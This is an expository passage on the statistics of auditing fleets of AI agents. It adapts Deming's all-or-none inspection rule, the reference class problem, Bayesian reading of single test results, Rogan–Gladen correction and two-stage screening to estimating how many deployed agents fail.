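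### Deming's all-or-none rule

W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician whose methods were influential in Japanese industry, used Mood's theorem in a 1950 textbook to argue against sampling inspection. If a sample cannot change the probability that an uninspected item is defective, the case for inspecting is the same for every item. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one item and k₂ the cost of letting a defective one through. Skipping the inspection costs p × k₂ on average, so inspection pays when

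p > k₁/k₂.

If the inequality holds, the company should inspect everything, and if p is below k₁/k₂, it should inspect nothing. Inspecting only some of the items always costs more than the better of these two choices.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) works through two of Deming's examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit, and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, but the company tested all of them and wasted $17.76 on each 60-circuit television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even error rate was 0.05%. The actual error rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

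Suppose that, for the fleet of 1,000, a test costs $20 and a missed failure costs $1,000. Testing then breaks even at a 2% failure rate. If each agent is known to have a 3% chance of failing, leaving one untested costs $30 on average, so the company should test all 1,000. If the known chance is 1%, the average cost falls to $10 and the company should test none.

The costs are hard to estimate. In the television example, every set goes through a final test, so a bad circuit leads to a repair and never reaches a customer. A company that deploys AI agents may have no final test, in which case k₂ must include the harm to users. Baudin considers the rule logically sound but notes that the cost of a defective item is mostly damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. Puntel adds that different cost assumptions can lead the same analyst to opposite answers, and that an analyst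 without good data tends to overestimate k₂ and inspect everything.

The rule also requires that items be independent of one another, that they all have the same known probability of being defective, and that the total cost be the sum of separate costs for each item. Under these conditions, no other inspection scheme does better on average, including schemes that decide after each result whether to continue. This remains true if the tests sometimes give wrong results, as long as the errors are independent.

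The second condition fails if, for example, a company can handle up to ten failures cheaply but faces a large fine for an eleventh. At a known failure rate of 3%, testing 800 of 1,000 agents leaves about six failing agents among the other 200. Stopping there may be cheaper than testing all the agents or none.

### Batches that vary

The more common objection is to the first condition, since the rate is seldom known. *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975) calls a stable process an achievement, which a manufacturer reaches by removing the special causes of variation one at a time. SPC for Excel accordingly warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. Puntel points out that control charts, which many opponents of acceptance sampling recommend in its place, also rely on samples. If the rate were known and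 constant, those samples would be as uninformative as any others.

Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, reports that in his experience most records of real lots fit a beta-binomial distribution. In this model, each lot has its own defect rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and the number of defective items in the lot follows a binomial distribution with that rate. Hald excludes lots made while the process was out of control, which he calls outliers. He agrees with Deming that a producer should accept every lot without inspection if the defect rate is constant and satisfactory and there are no outliers. When the rate varies, a sample helps identify both outliers and bad lots from normal production.

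Mood's theorem does not apply to such lots, because a failure in the sample is evidence that the lot's failure rate is high, which makes failures in the remainder more probable. The next table shows the probability that an untested agent is failing under three assumptions, all with an average of 30 failing agents per 1,000. The varying rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 97, which has a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points.

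| What the auditor knows beforehand | After 0 failures in 100 | After 5 failures in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 agents in the fleet are failing | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Each agent independently has a 3% chance of failing | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| The rate varies from fleet to fleet and averages 3% | 1.5% | 4.0% |

If the auditor knows exactly how many agents in the fleet fail, each failure found leaves fewer among the rest, so a sample with many failures makes the untested agents less likely to fail. But if the failure rate varies between fleets and isn't known in advance, such a sample suggests a high rate across the fleet, which makes the untested agents more likely to fail. AI auditors will usually face the second case, since a company would need a long record of comparable fleets to know its rate in advance, and a change of model or supplier could make that record obsolete.

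The company can then use a sample of 100 agents to decide what to do with the other 900. With the costs above and a uniform prior, one failure in the sample gives an untested agent a 2/102 probability of failing, just under the 2% break-even rate. Two failures raise it to 3/102, well above that rate. If the choice is between testing all the remaining agents and testing none, the company should stop after zero or one failure and test the rest after two or more. Deming's comparison of costs still applies, with p now estimated from the sample.

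The rule minimises average cost, so it needs the probability, which is an average, and not the upper bound. After a clean sample, the probability is 0.98%, which suggests stopping, while the upper bound for the untested group is 3.1%, which would suggest testing all 900. A company that cares more about avoiding the worst case may still prefer to act on the bound.

In one of Hald's models, the best sample size grows with the logarithm of the lot size when the defect rate is constant, but with the two-thirds power of the lot size when the rate varies. The size need not be exact for large lots, since a sample half or twice the best size is still about 88% efficient or better by his measure of avoidable cost. But a very small sample can easily miss a high defect rate. Wheeler describes a plant that made 72,000 pieces every half hour and accepted or rejected them all based on a sample of six.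 If 10% of the pieces were defective, all six would pass 53% of the time.

### Showing that every system passes

Some users need every system to pass, for instance because one failing agent could leak the whole company's data. Showing this by sampling takes many tests. If exactly one of the 1,000 agents is failing, a random sample of n agents includes it with probability n/1,000, so the auditor must test 950 agents to have a 95% chance of catching it. For the same chance of catching at least one failing agent, the auditor must test 777 agents if two are failing, 450 if five are failing and 258 if ten are failing.

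A prior does not help much unless it is optimistic. With a uniform prior, the probability that the whole fleet is sound after n clean tests is (n + 1)/1,001, which also first reaches 95% at 950 tests. With the Jeffreys prior, reaching 95% takes 903 tests. At that point the auditor may as well test the remaining agents, since stopping early avoids less than a tenth of the tests.

A long record can make it probable that a new batch has no defects, even before any of it is tested. Baudin considers a supplier that has delivered a million parts, three of them defective. If the supplier's performance has not changed, the probability that the next 1,000 parts are all good is 99.6%. The defect rate is almost known, which is close to the situation in Mood's theorem, so a clean sample helps mainly by reducing the number of parts left uninspected. Finding no defects in 260 of the 1,000 parts raises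 the probability to 99.7%, and finding none in 760 raises it to 99.9%.

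## Choosing the group a named system belongs to

The fleet's figures apply to a named agent only if the user knows nothing that sets it apart from the others, and users usually know a good deal. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents and knows exactly how many are failing: 20 in the whole fleet (2%), 15 of the 300 that run on an outdated model (5%), and two of the 200 built for one customer (1%). Agent 417 runs on the outdated model and was built for that customer. All three rates are correct and agent 417 belongs to all three groups, so the totals do not settle how likely it is to fail.

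A reference class is a group in which the frequency of a property serves as the probability that one member has it. The difficulty of choosing this group is the reference class problem. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, traces the problem to the logician John Venn in 1866 and takes the standard statement of it from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in 1949 that an individual can belong to many classes, which give different probabilities.

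The groups can be combined by looking only at agents that belong to all of them. But if 40 agents both run on the outdated model and serve this customer, and nobody has counted the failures among them, the group totals are consistent with anywhere from zero to two failures, or 0% to 5%. Adding the payment tool as a criterion would shrink the group again.

Small groups also have too little data when the audit uses a sample instead of exact totals. The next table assumes that the clean sample of 100 happened to include a tenth of each group. The last column applies Laplace's rule to each group separately.

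| Group that includes agent 417 | Agents | Tested, all passed | 95% upper bound | Chance that agent 417 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 1,000 | 100 | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Same model | 300 | 30 | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| Same customer | 200 | 20 | 13.0% | 4.5% |
| Can make payments | 10 | 1 | 90.0% | 33.3% |

No group had any failures, so the figures differ only because the auditor tested fewer agents in the smaller groups. The 33% for payment agents mostly reflects the uniform prior, whose mean is 50%.

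### Dawid on group frequencies and individual risk

Dawid considers two justifications for inferring a probability for one member from a group's frequency, a step he calls "group to individual" inference. People who define probability as a long-run frequency can take this step only if the members are identical in every relevant respect. People who treat probability as a personal betting rate need only regard the members as exchangeable. Both conditions are reasonable for tosses of a coin but hard to meet for a person.

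Dawid's example is Sam, whose life insurer wants to know the probability that he will die within a year. The insurer can find people who match Sam on age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise, and use their death rate. Dawid agrees that this figure is helpful, but it depends on which characteristics the insurer decided to match, and it may leave out something relevant that the insurer knows about Sam.

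If the figure settled on a limit as the insurer matched Sam on more characteristics, Dawid would call that limit the "deep" risk, but he sees little evidence that it exists. Evidence would be hard to collect because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. The same happens in a fleet of separately configured agents. If the auditor matches on agent 417's full set of prompts, tools, memory and settings, the group contains only agent 417, which nobody has tested.

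Dawid also considers how to judge whether a student, Karl, will fail his statistics exam. One could use Karl's failure rate in other subjects or the other students' failure rate in statistics. Either rate is defensible, and the two usually differ because they draw on different information. An auditor faces the same choice between agent 417's record on earlier tests and other agents' results on the new one. Ideally, the auditor would use both to estimate how good the agent is and how hard the test is. Dawid notes that this is possible in principle but takes advanced mathematics.

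Dawid also tries the opposite approach, starting with a probability for each individual and comparing those probabilities with what happens. If a weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 30% of them. The forecasts should also match the outcomes on any subset of days chosen using only the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Dawid shows that if two forecasters use the same information and pass every such test, their forecasts must agree in the long run.

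This seems to determine the individual probabilities, but only in the limit and relative to the information used. The forecasts would still pass if they were changed on any finite number of days. There is also no general method for producing forecasts that are sure to pass. Dawid therefore finds neither route fully satisfactory, though he would keep the idea of individual risk for practical use, provided that people explain what they mean by it.

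Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and argues that every probability depends on a choice of what to take into account. He uses Dawid's example of the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. In Höltgen's account, the doctors described her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up how often such women get breast cancer. Other doctors might have described her differently and reached a different number. Dawid traces the figure to a testing company's website, which gave the risk as "up to 87%", so 87% may have been the top of a range.

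### Probabilities for a single patient

Doctors face the same problem whenever they apply a clinical trial to a patient. Fuller's *Epidemiologic Evidence* discusses a chart doctors use to explain statins, which lower cholesterol. In a low-risk population, three in 100 untreated people have a heart attack within ten years, compared with two in 100 of those who take a statin. Doctors tend to tell a patient that the drug lowers "your risk" from 3% to 2%, as if the 3% were a physical tendency in the patient's body.

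Fuller objects that trials do not measure such tendencies. A die with three orange faces out of 100 has a 3% tendency to land on orange, which one can find by examining the die. A trial is more like an urn in which three of 100 balls are orange. Each ball is either orange or not, and the 3% depends on the other balls in the urn. The average can also be far off for a particular patient, since the rate of heart attack or stroke ranges from below 1% to above 50% across common groups of patients. Fuller proposes reading the 3% as a credence, the degree of belief a doctor should have given the evidence.

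Devanesan replies that this does not solve the main problem, because a rational credence must take account of everything the doctor knows. The patient may also be a diabetic, a smoker or an athlete, each with a different rate. In his example, a patient takes two drugs and the doctor knows the effect of each alone, but together the effects might add up, cancel out or do harm. Devanesan argues that without evidence on how the drugs interact, there is no rational way to set the credence. He cites the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that every interpretation of probability either faces the reference class problem or leaves beliefs so unconstrained that they give no guidance.

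Fuller partly anticipates this. His proposal assumes that the doctor has no independent evidence about the patient, and he suggests that a doctor who has such evidence should start from the group's rate and update it. But updating from 2% because agent 417 runs on an outdated model requires knowing how much more often such agents fail, and whether the payment tool increases that difference. Devanesan thinks the solution is to use causal models, which describe how each factor contributes to the outcome.

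Fuller's reading of the number fits a fleet in which each agent either is or is not failing. Agent 417's status is then already fixed, so a probability of 2% describes what someone knows about it. Devanesan is right that this does not settle which group the number should come from.

### Limits that need no assumptions

Some conclusions about a group follow from the fleet's failing share by counting alone. Suppose a share x of the fleet is failing and the group makes up a share y of the fleet. The group cannot contain more failing agents than the fleet has, or more than its own size. The agents outside the group make up 1 − y of the fleet, so if x is larger than that, the excess of x + y − 1 must be inside the group. Dividing by the group's size gives

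max(0, (x + y − 1)/y) ≤ failing share of the group ≤ min(1, x/y).

With x = 3% and y = 2%, the fleet of 1,000 has 30 failing agents and the group has 20 members. All 20 or none could be failing, so the limits on the group's failing share are 0% and 100%, and the fleet's figure does not narrow them. With y = 30%, the group has 300 members and at most 30 of them are failing, so the limits are 0% and 10%. The lower limit is above zero only when x and y add up to more than 100%, so when x is low, the group must be nearly the whole fleet.

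An auditor who has only an upper bound on x can substitute it into the upper limit. After the clean sample of 100, at most 28 of the 1,000 agents are failing, so at most 9.3% of any group of 300 are failing. This bound can limit the failing share to 5% only for groups of at least 560. If a group has 28 or fewer members, all of them could be failing without exceeding the fleet's bound.

If the fleet's bound is correct, these limits hold for every group at once, so the 95% confidence covers even groups that someone thinks of after seeing the results. In the first table, the bound for each smaller group comes from that group's own tests, and the 95% confidence applies only to one group chosen in advance. For the 300 agents on the outdated model, that bound is 9.0%, which is still hardly tighter than the limit from the fleet's bound.

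### A small failing group inside a passing audit

The deployment described earlier, which fails in 15% of the cases in one small group and in 2% of all others, comes from the fourth study in deVadoss's paper on certificates. The study uses invented failure rates and tests no real system. If the permitted limit is 5%, an audit of 400 cases passes the deployment with probability 0.849 when the group makes up 1% of cases, 0.628 when it makes up 5% and 0.042 when it makes up 20%. The overall failure rate is below the limit as long as the group makes up less than about 23% of cases, so an auditor who passes such a deployment is right that the overall rate is within the limit.

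A guarantee for the group itself requires 312 cases from that group, the smallest number that gives a group with an acceptable failure rate an 80% chance of passing. If the group makes up 1% of all cases, collecting those 312 by sampling from the whole deployment requires 31,200 cases.

deVadoss concludes that the 400-case audit is no evidence at all about the group, not even weak evidence. The audit contains about four cases from the group, and a certificate at his error level takes at least 72 clean ones. If "evidence" means support for a guarantee without further assumptions, he is right, because an overall rate of 5% is compatible with a group of this size that always fails.

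The statement is too strong as a claim about degree of belief. Four cases would all pass 92% of the time if the group's failure rate is 2%, and 52% of the time if it is 15%, so four passes favour the lower rate a little. Results from outside the group can be much stronger evidence if there is reason to think the group resembles the rest of the fleet.

Suppose someone gives a 90% probability that payment agents fail at the same rate as other agents and a 10% probability that their rate is unrelated, with a uniform prior for each rate. The auditor tests 100 other agents and all pass. The probability that a given payment agent fails drops from 50% to

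0.9 × 1/102 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 5.9%.

The audit has changed this person's belief a great deal, even though it included no payment agents. But 5 of the remaining 5.9 percentage points come from the possibility that payment agents are different, and more tests on other agents can't reduce that part. Five clean tests on payment agents would lower the probability to about 1.2%. With full exchangeability, it would already be 1% after the first 100 tests. So how much a user can learn about a small group from a fleet audit depends mainly on how confident they are that the group is typical.

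### The dispute over individual error margins

Forensic psychologists have argued at length about how wide the margin of error is when a group's probability is applied to one member, because courts use scoring tools to judge whether an offender will be violent again. One such tool, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorts offenders into nine categories. Of the 618 offenders in its data, 192 committed further violence. The rate rises from none of the 11 people in the lowest category to all nine people in the highest.

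In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) defend their claim that the margins of error for individuals are very large. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people (35%) were violent again. Hart and colleagues had calculated a 95% interval of 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for an individual. They got the second interval by entering a sample size of one into Wilson's formula, a standard formula for the margin of error of a proportion.

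Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, call the second interval meaningless. The formula describes how far the rate in a sample may be from the rate in the population it came from. A sample of one cannot have a rate of 35%, because one person either reoffends or does not. The formula also estimates the group's rate whatever the sample size. In a card game from the original argument, which Dawid quotes, a player wins unless the card is a diamond. The chance of winning a deal is exactly 75%, yet the formula with a sample of one gives an interval of 12% to 99%.

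An auditor could make the same mistake with the zero-failure bound. Setting n = 1 gives 1 − 0.05 = 95%, which is the upper bound on a fleet's failing share after one clean test. This figure is irrelevant to how uncertain the auditor should be about agent 417 after 100 clean tests.

Imrey and Dawid distinguish "individualized" risk, the rate in a group of people who share some of a person's characteristics, from "individual" risk, which belongs to that person alone and may differ from everyone else's. The data give an interval for individualized risk that narrows as the group grows, but they give no interval, however wide, for individual risk.

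To show why, they compare two populations. In one, everybody has a 60% chance of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. If a researcher picks two people at random and observes each once, both reoffend with probability 36%, exactly one does with probability 48%, and neither does with probability 16%. These figures are the same for both populations, and observing more people once each does not help. Only repeated observations of the same people could distinguish the populations.

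Hart and colleagues concede that their method has conceptual and statistical problems, but they blame the tools' developers for building them in a way that prevented a better calculation. They also argue that rejecting their intervals only means that the margins of error for individuals are unknown or incalculable, which they consider unacceptable for tools that courts rely on. In *Another Look at the (Im‐)Precision of Individual Risk Estimates*, Hart and Cooke (2013) calculated new intervals from data on 90 sex offenders, using logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a person's scores. Imrey and Dawid reply that these intervals still describe groups, each consisting of everyone with the same score. The intervals were wide because only 16 of the 90 had reoffended, and more data would narrow them.

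The two sides therefore disagree about whether a better statistical method could give a margin of error for an individual's own risk. Hart and colleagues think logistic regression or a similar method could, but the comparison of the two populations shows that no method can do so from single observations of other people without further assumptions. The sides also disagree about whether lacking such a margin disqualifies the tools. Imrey and Dawid have the better argument here too, because requiring knowledge of individual risks would rule out every method of assessment, including a psychiatrist's judgement. Courts can reduce violence by acting on reliable group rates even if they never learn which decisions were right, and a company can likewise reduce failures by restricting the groups of agents that fail most often. A customer who depends on a single agent benefits less from being right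 on average but, unlike a court, can run the agent many times and observe it directly.

### Narrow groups, wide groups and stratified samples

In practice, someone has to pick a group. Dawid gives the example of Cain, a prisoner who is up for parole. An assessor who uses everything known about Cain might reach a very informative probability, but would find it hard to show that such detailed forecasts are reliable. If the assessor uses only a few simple characteristics, there are enough similar prisoners to check the forecasts against. Dawid thinks losing some detail is often worth it, and suggests that a law could specify which characteristics to use.

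Höltgen's account offers a way to decide which characteristics matter. He calls a set of probabilities calibrated if they add up to the number of events that occur. He proves that probabilities predict the total gain or loss correctly if they are calibrated within each set of events with equal stakes. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 agents are failing. Giving every agent a 2% probability of failing is then calibrated for the whole fleet. But if an ordinary failure costs $1,000 and a failing payment agent costs $100,000, the predicted loss is $39,800. The actual loss is $20,000 if none of the ten payment agents is failing and $1,010,000 if all of them are. An auditor should therefore examine payment agents separately, even with no reason to think they fail more often.

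A statistical model can partly make up for the lack of data in narrow groups. For the nine categories of the violence tool, Imrey and Dawid fitted a curve that assumes the risk rises steadily from one category to the next. The curve narrowed the 95% interval for the eighth category, which has only 29 people, from 58–88% to 66–80%, and the interval for the first, which has 11, from 0–26% to 2–6%. An auditor could do the same with agents grouped by how many tools they have, if the share that fails plausibly rises with that number. The added precision depends on the assumption, however. All nine people in the highest category were violent again, but the model's interval for that category ends at 89%.

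An auditor can collect the missing data through stratified sampling. This means dividing the fleet into groups, called strata, before sampling, and then drawing agents at random from each one. The auditor can give small or important groups more than their proportional share of tests. The table compares two ways to allocate 100 tests, assuming that every tested agent passes. The 95% confidence level applies to each group's bound separately.

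| Group | Agents | Proportional tests | Upper bound | Uneven tests | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can make payments | 10 | 1 | 9 agents (90%) | 10 | 0 agents (0%) |
| Outdated model, no payments | 290 | 29 | 27 agents (9.3%) | 40 | 19 agents (6.6%) |
| All others | 700 | 70 | 27 agents (3.9%) | 50 | 39 agents (5.6%) |

Nine additional tests remove all doubt about the payment agents. However, the upper bound for all 1,000 agents rises from 28 to 39, because failing agents in the largest group are now easier to miss. Stratifying also reduces the number of cases that deVadoss calculates. If the auditor can select cases from the small group directly, the guarantee for that group takes 312 cases instead of 31,200.

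When agents in some groups are more likely to be tested than others, the auditor must weight the results by group size to estimate the share of the fleet that fails. Suppose the uneven audit finds two failures among the ten payment agents, two among the 40 on the outdated model and none among the other 50. Of the agents tested, 4% failed. But the 40 agents on the outdated model represent 290 in the fleet, so an estimated 2 + 290 × 2/40 = 16.5 agents fail, or about 1.7% of the fleet.

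The auditor also has to fix the groups before seeing the results. Otherwise, an operator could arrange the groups so that each one passes, which deVadoss compares to gerrymandering. To have 95% confidence that the bounds for several groups all hold, the auditor applies the Bonferroni correction, which requires more tests of each group.

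## Reading one system's own test result

Testing agent 417 itself gives the auditor direct evidence about that agent. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the test is wrong. Sensitivity is the probability that a test flags a failing system, and specificity is the probability that it passes a system that is not failing.

Suppose 3% of the 1,000 agents are failing, and the test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. If the auditor tests every agent, the average outcome is:

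| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing agents | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Sound agents | 48.5 | 921.5 | 970 |
| All agents | 72.5 | 927.5 | 1,000 |

If the test flags agent 417, the probability that the agent is failing is 24/72.5, or about 33%. If the test doesn't flag it, that probability is 6/927.5, or about 0.65%.

Bayes' theorem gives the same figures for any failing share p, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp:

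P(failing, if flagged) = Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

P(failing, if passed) = (1 − Se) × p / [(1 − Se) × p + Sp × (1 − p)].

The first probability is the positive predictive value. Subtracting the second from 1 gives the negative predictive value, the probability that a passed agent is sound, which is 99.35% here.

People often mistake the sensitivity for the positive predictive value. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a prostate cancer test that is positive for about 86% of patients with the disease. The 86% describes only people who have cancer, so it doesn't follow that someone who tests positive almost certainly has it.

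### The starting probability

Sensitivity and specificity stay roughly the same when a condition becomes more or less common, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, but predictive values change. For the same test:

| Failing share | Flagged agent is failing | Passed agent is failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 13.9% | 0.21% |
| 3% | 33.1% | 0.65% |
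| 10% | 64.0% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 87.3% | 8.3% |

If a condition is rare enough, most positive results will be false, even from a very accurate test. *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics* describes a blood marker for ovarian cancer whose sensitivity and specificity could both be close to 100%, yet only about four in 100 people who test positive would have the disease.

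The choice of reference class therefore matters for tested agents too. In the earlier example, 5% of agents on agent 417's outdated model were failing, compared with 1% of those built for its customer. If the auditor starts from 5%, a flag raises the chance that the agent is failing to 46%, compared with 14% if the auditor starts from 1%. If the auditor tested agent 417 because users had complained about it, the starting probability should be higher than for an agent picked at random.

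The starting value should also be a probability, not the audit's upper bound. If the auditor enters the bound, both formulas give upper limits. An upper limit is useful for an agent that passed, but "at most 33%" is little help for a flagged one, because the flag could still mean almost nothing.

The calculation is easier to do by hand with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an agent is failing by the positive likelihood ratio, Se/(1 − Sp), which is 16 in this example. The odds rise from 30:970 to 480:970, a probability of 33%, as before. Rules of thumb for this ratio are unsafe when failures are rare. The review *Medical Diagnostic Tests* counts any ratio above 10 as convincing evidence, but two out of three flags in this example are wrong even though the ratio is 16.

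### Correcting the failing share for test errors

In the first table, the test flags 7.25% of the fleet although only 3% is failing. In general, the flagged share q is

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p),

and solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

With q = 7.25%, this gives (0.0725 − 0.05)/0.75 = 3%.

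Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the formula to 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of them, or 5.3%. In another study of people whose status was known, the test had a sensitivity of 208/221 and a specificity of 31/32. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The specificity estimate comes from 32 people, one of whom had a false positive. If that person had tested negative, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%.

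The formula for the variance shows why specificity matters so much. If the auditor tests n agents from the fleet, and estimates sensitivity from m failing agents and specificity from r sound ones, the variance is

[q(1 − q)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

When failures are rare, p² is tiny and (1 − p)² is close to 1, so uncertainty about the sensitivity hardly matters and uncertainty about the specificity counts almost in full. In the HIV example, uncertainty about the specificity accounts for about four fifths of the variance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is small, as it is for poor tests. When the denominator is zero, the test flags failing and sound agents equally often, so its results can't help tell them apart.

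The estimate can also be negative. If a sample of 100 agents produces four flags, fewer than the five expected from a fleet with no failing agents, the formula gives −1.3%. A negative estimate may be due to chance, or the assumed specificity may be too low. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one set of films was based on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

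An auditor who has to decide whether a fleet passes can adjust the limit instead of the estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models. If the permitted failing share is 5%, the test in the running example would flag 8.75% of a fleet exactly at the limit. Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 agents from a much larger fleet. If the error rates are known exactly, the paper's method passes the fleet at 95% confidence when the test flags less than about 7.3% of them. If the auditor has estimated the same error rates from 50 failing and 50 sound agents, the flagged share has to be below 3.7%. A fleet with no failing agents would normally fail that audit, because the test flags 5% of sound agents on average.

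### A clean sample from a test that misses failures

The earlier bound of 2.95% for a clean sample of 100 assumed a perfect test. With a sensitivity below 1, a randomly drawn agent is both failing and flagged with probability p × Se. If there are no false alarms, the probability that all n agents pass is (1 − p × Se)^n. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, give the equivalent formula for showing that cattle herds are free of a disease. Setting the probability equal to α and solving for p gives

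upper bound = [1 − α^(1/n)] / Se.

With a sensitivity of 0.5, the bound after 100 clean tests is 2.95%/0.5 = 5.9%. In the fleet of 1,000, the hypergeometric formula, adjusted for test errors, gives a bound of 57 failing agents instead of 28. Some of these may be in the sample, because an agent that passes may not be sound. Bounding the failing share of a large fleet at 1% also takes more clean tests, 598 instead of 299.

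False alarms do not invalidate this bound, since they only make a clean sample less likely. But with a specificity of 0.95, even a fleet with no failing agents would produce no flags in 100 tests only 0.6% of the time, so an auditor who sees none should check that the test is working. Meletis and colleagues note that disease surveillance usually treats specificity as perfect, because vets investigate every positive result until they confirm or dismiss it. A "clean sample" can then include flags that the follow-up dismissed, but any failing agent that the follow-up wrongly clears lowers the sensitivity of the whole procedure.

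If the sensitivity is unknown, a clean sample gives no bound. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them. The Rogan–Gladen formula cannot correct for this, because it gives zero or less when nothing is flagged. The gate missed the defects because it reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. An LLM judge had noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but nobody had connected its verdicts to the gate.

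### Testing flagged systems again

Two-stage screening applies a second test to the agents that the first one flags, about 73 in the running example. If the second test has the same sensitivity and specificity and its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags 80% of the 24 failing agents and 5% of the 48.5 sound ones. That leaves 19.2 failing and 2.4 sound agents with two flags, so the probability that an agent flagged twice is failing is 89%. Each flag makes the odds that an agent is failing 16 times higher.

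The auditor could instead retest the agents that pass, and flag any agent that fails either test. The table compares the rules for 30 failing and 970 sound agents.

| Rule | Failing agents flagged | Sound agents flagged | Flagged agent is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 24 | 48.5 | 33% |
| Both tests must flag | 19.2 | 2.4 | 89% |
| Either test may flag | 28.8 | 94.6 | 23% |

Requiring two flags removes most false alarms but misses almost 11 failing agents instead of six. An agent that the second test clears is still more likely to be failing than one that passed the first test. Its probability of failing is 9.4%, three times the fleet average.

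*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) calculates the same trade-off for COVID-19. It assumes that a rapid test has 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity, and a laboratory test has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Requiring both to be positive gives 63% sensitivity and 99.94% specificity. Among 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected, false positives fall from 2,400 with the rapid test alone to 48, but missed infections rise from 6,000 to 7,400.

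All these figures depend on the two tests making independent errors. If the second test repeats every mistake of the first, it flags the same 24 failing and 48.5 sound agents, and the probability stays at 33%. This would happen if an auditor ran a deterministic grader twice on the same transcript. Between these extremes, the probability that both tests flag a sound agent is

(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) + c,

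where c is the covariance of their errors on sound agents. With independent errors c is zero and the result is 0.25%. With identical errors it is 5%.

Using a different model as the second grader may help less than expected. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine LLM judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while equally accurate judges with independent errors would have been right 99.99% of the time. If two graders' errors had that correlation among both failing and sound agents, two flags would raise the 33% to about 51%, far short of 89%.

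*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* says tests are plausibly independent only if they rely on different biology, such as a visible lesion and a genetic test. For an AI agent, a comparable pair might be a judge that reads the transcript and a script that checks what changed in the database. A human reviewer is another option. In one batch, Zhang and colleagues had a second reviewer try to refute each of 147 suspected problems, and 85 survived.

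### The false discovery rate

When an auditor publishes a list of flagged agents from a fleet, the false discovery rate is the expected proportion of those agents that are sound. In the running example, it is about 67% after one test and 11% after two independent ones. It is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, the proportion of sound agents that the test flags, which is only 5%. An operator who hears "5% false positives" may shut down the 73 flagged agents expecting three or four of them to be sound, when 48 or 49 would be.

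A single test of the same sensitivity would need a specificity of 99.7% to keep the false discovery rate at 10%. If the test gives a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor can raise the threshold for a flag, but will then miss more failing agents.

In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure for setting this threshold without knowing the failing share. The auditor first calculates each agent's p-value, the probability that a sound agent would score at least as badly. The auditor then sorts the 1,000 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most k × 0.1/1,000, and flags the first k agents. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below 10% if the agents' results are independent. The yes-or-no test in the running example is too crude for this procedure. All 73 agents that the test flags have a p-value of 0.05, which is above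 the limit of 0.0073 for k = 73, so the procedure would flag no agents.

### Where sensitivity and specificity come from

An auditor can measure a test's errors only on systems whose true status is known without relying on that test. The auditor can plant faults in sound systems and count how many the test finds. This provides as many failing examples as the auditor wants, whereas a fleet with 30 failing agents provides at most 30, and someone would have to find them first.

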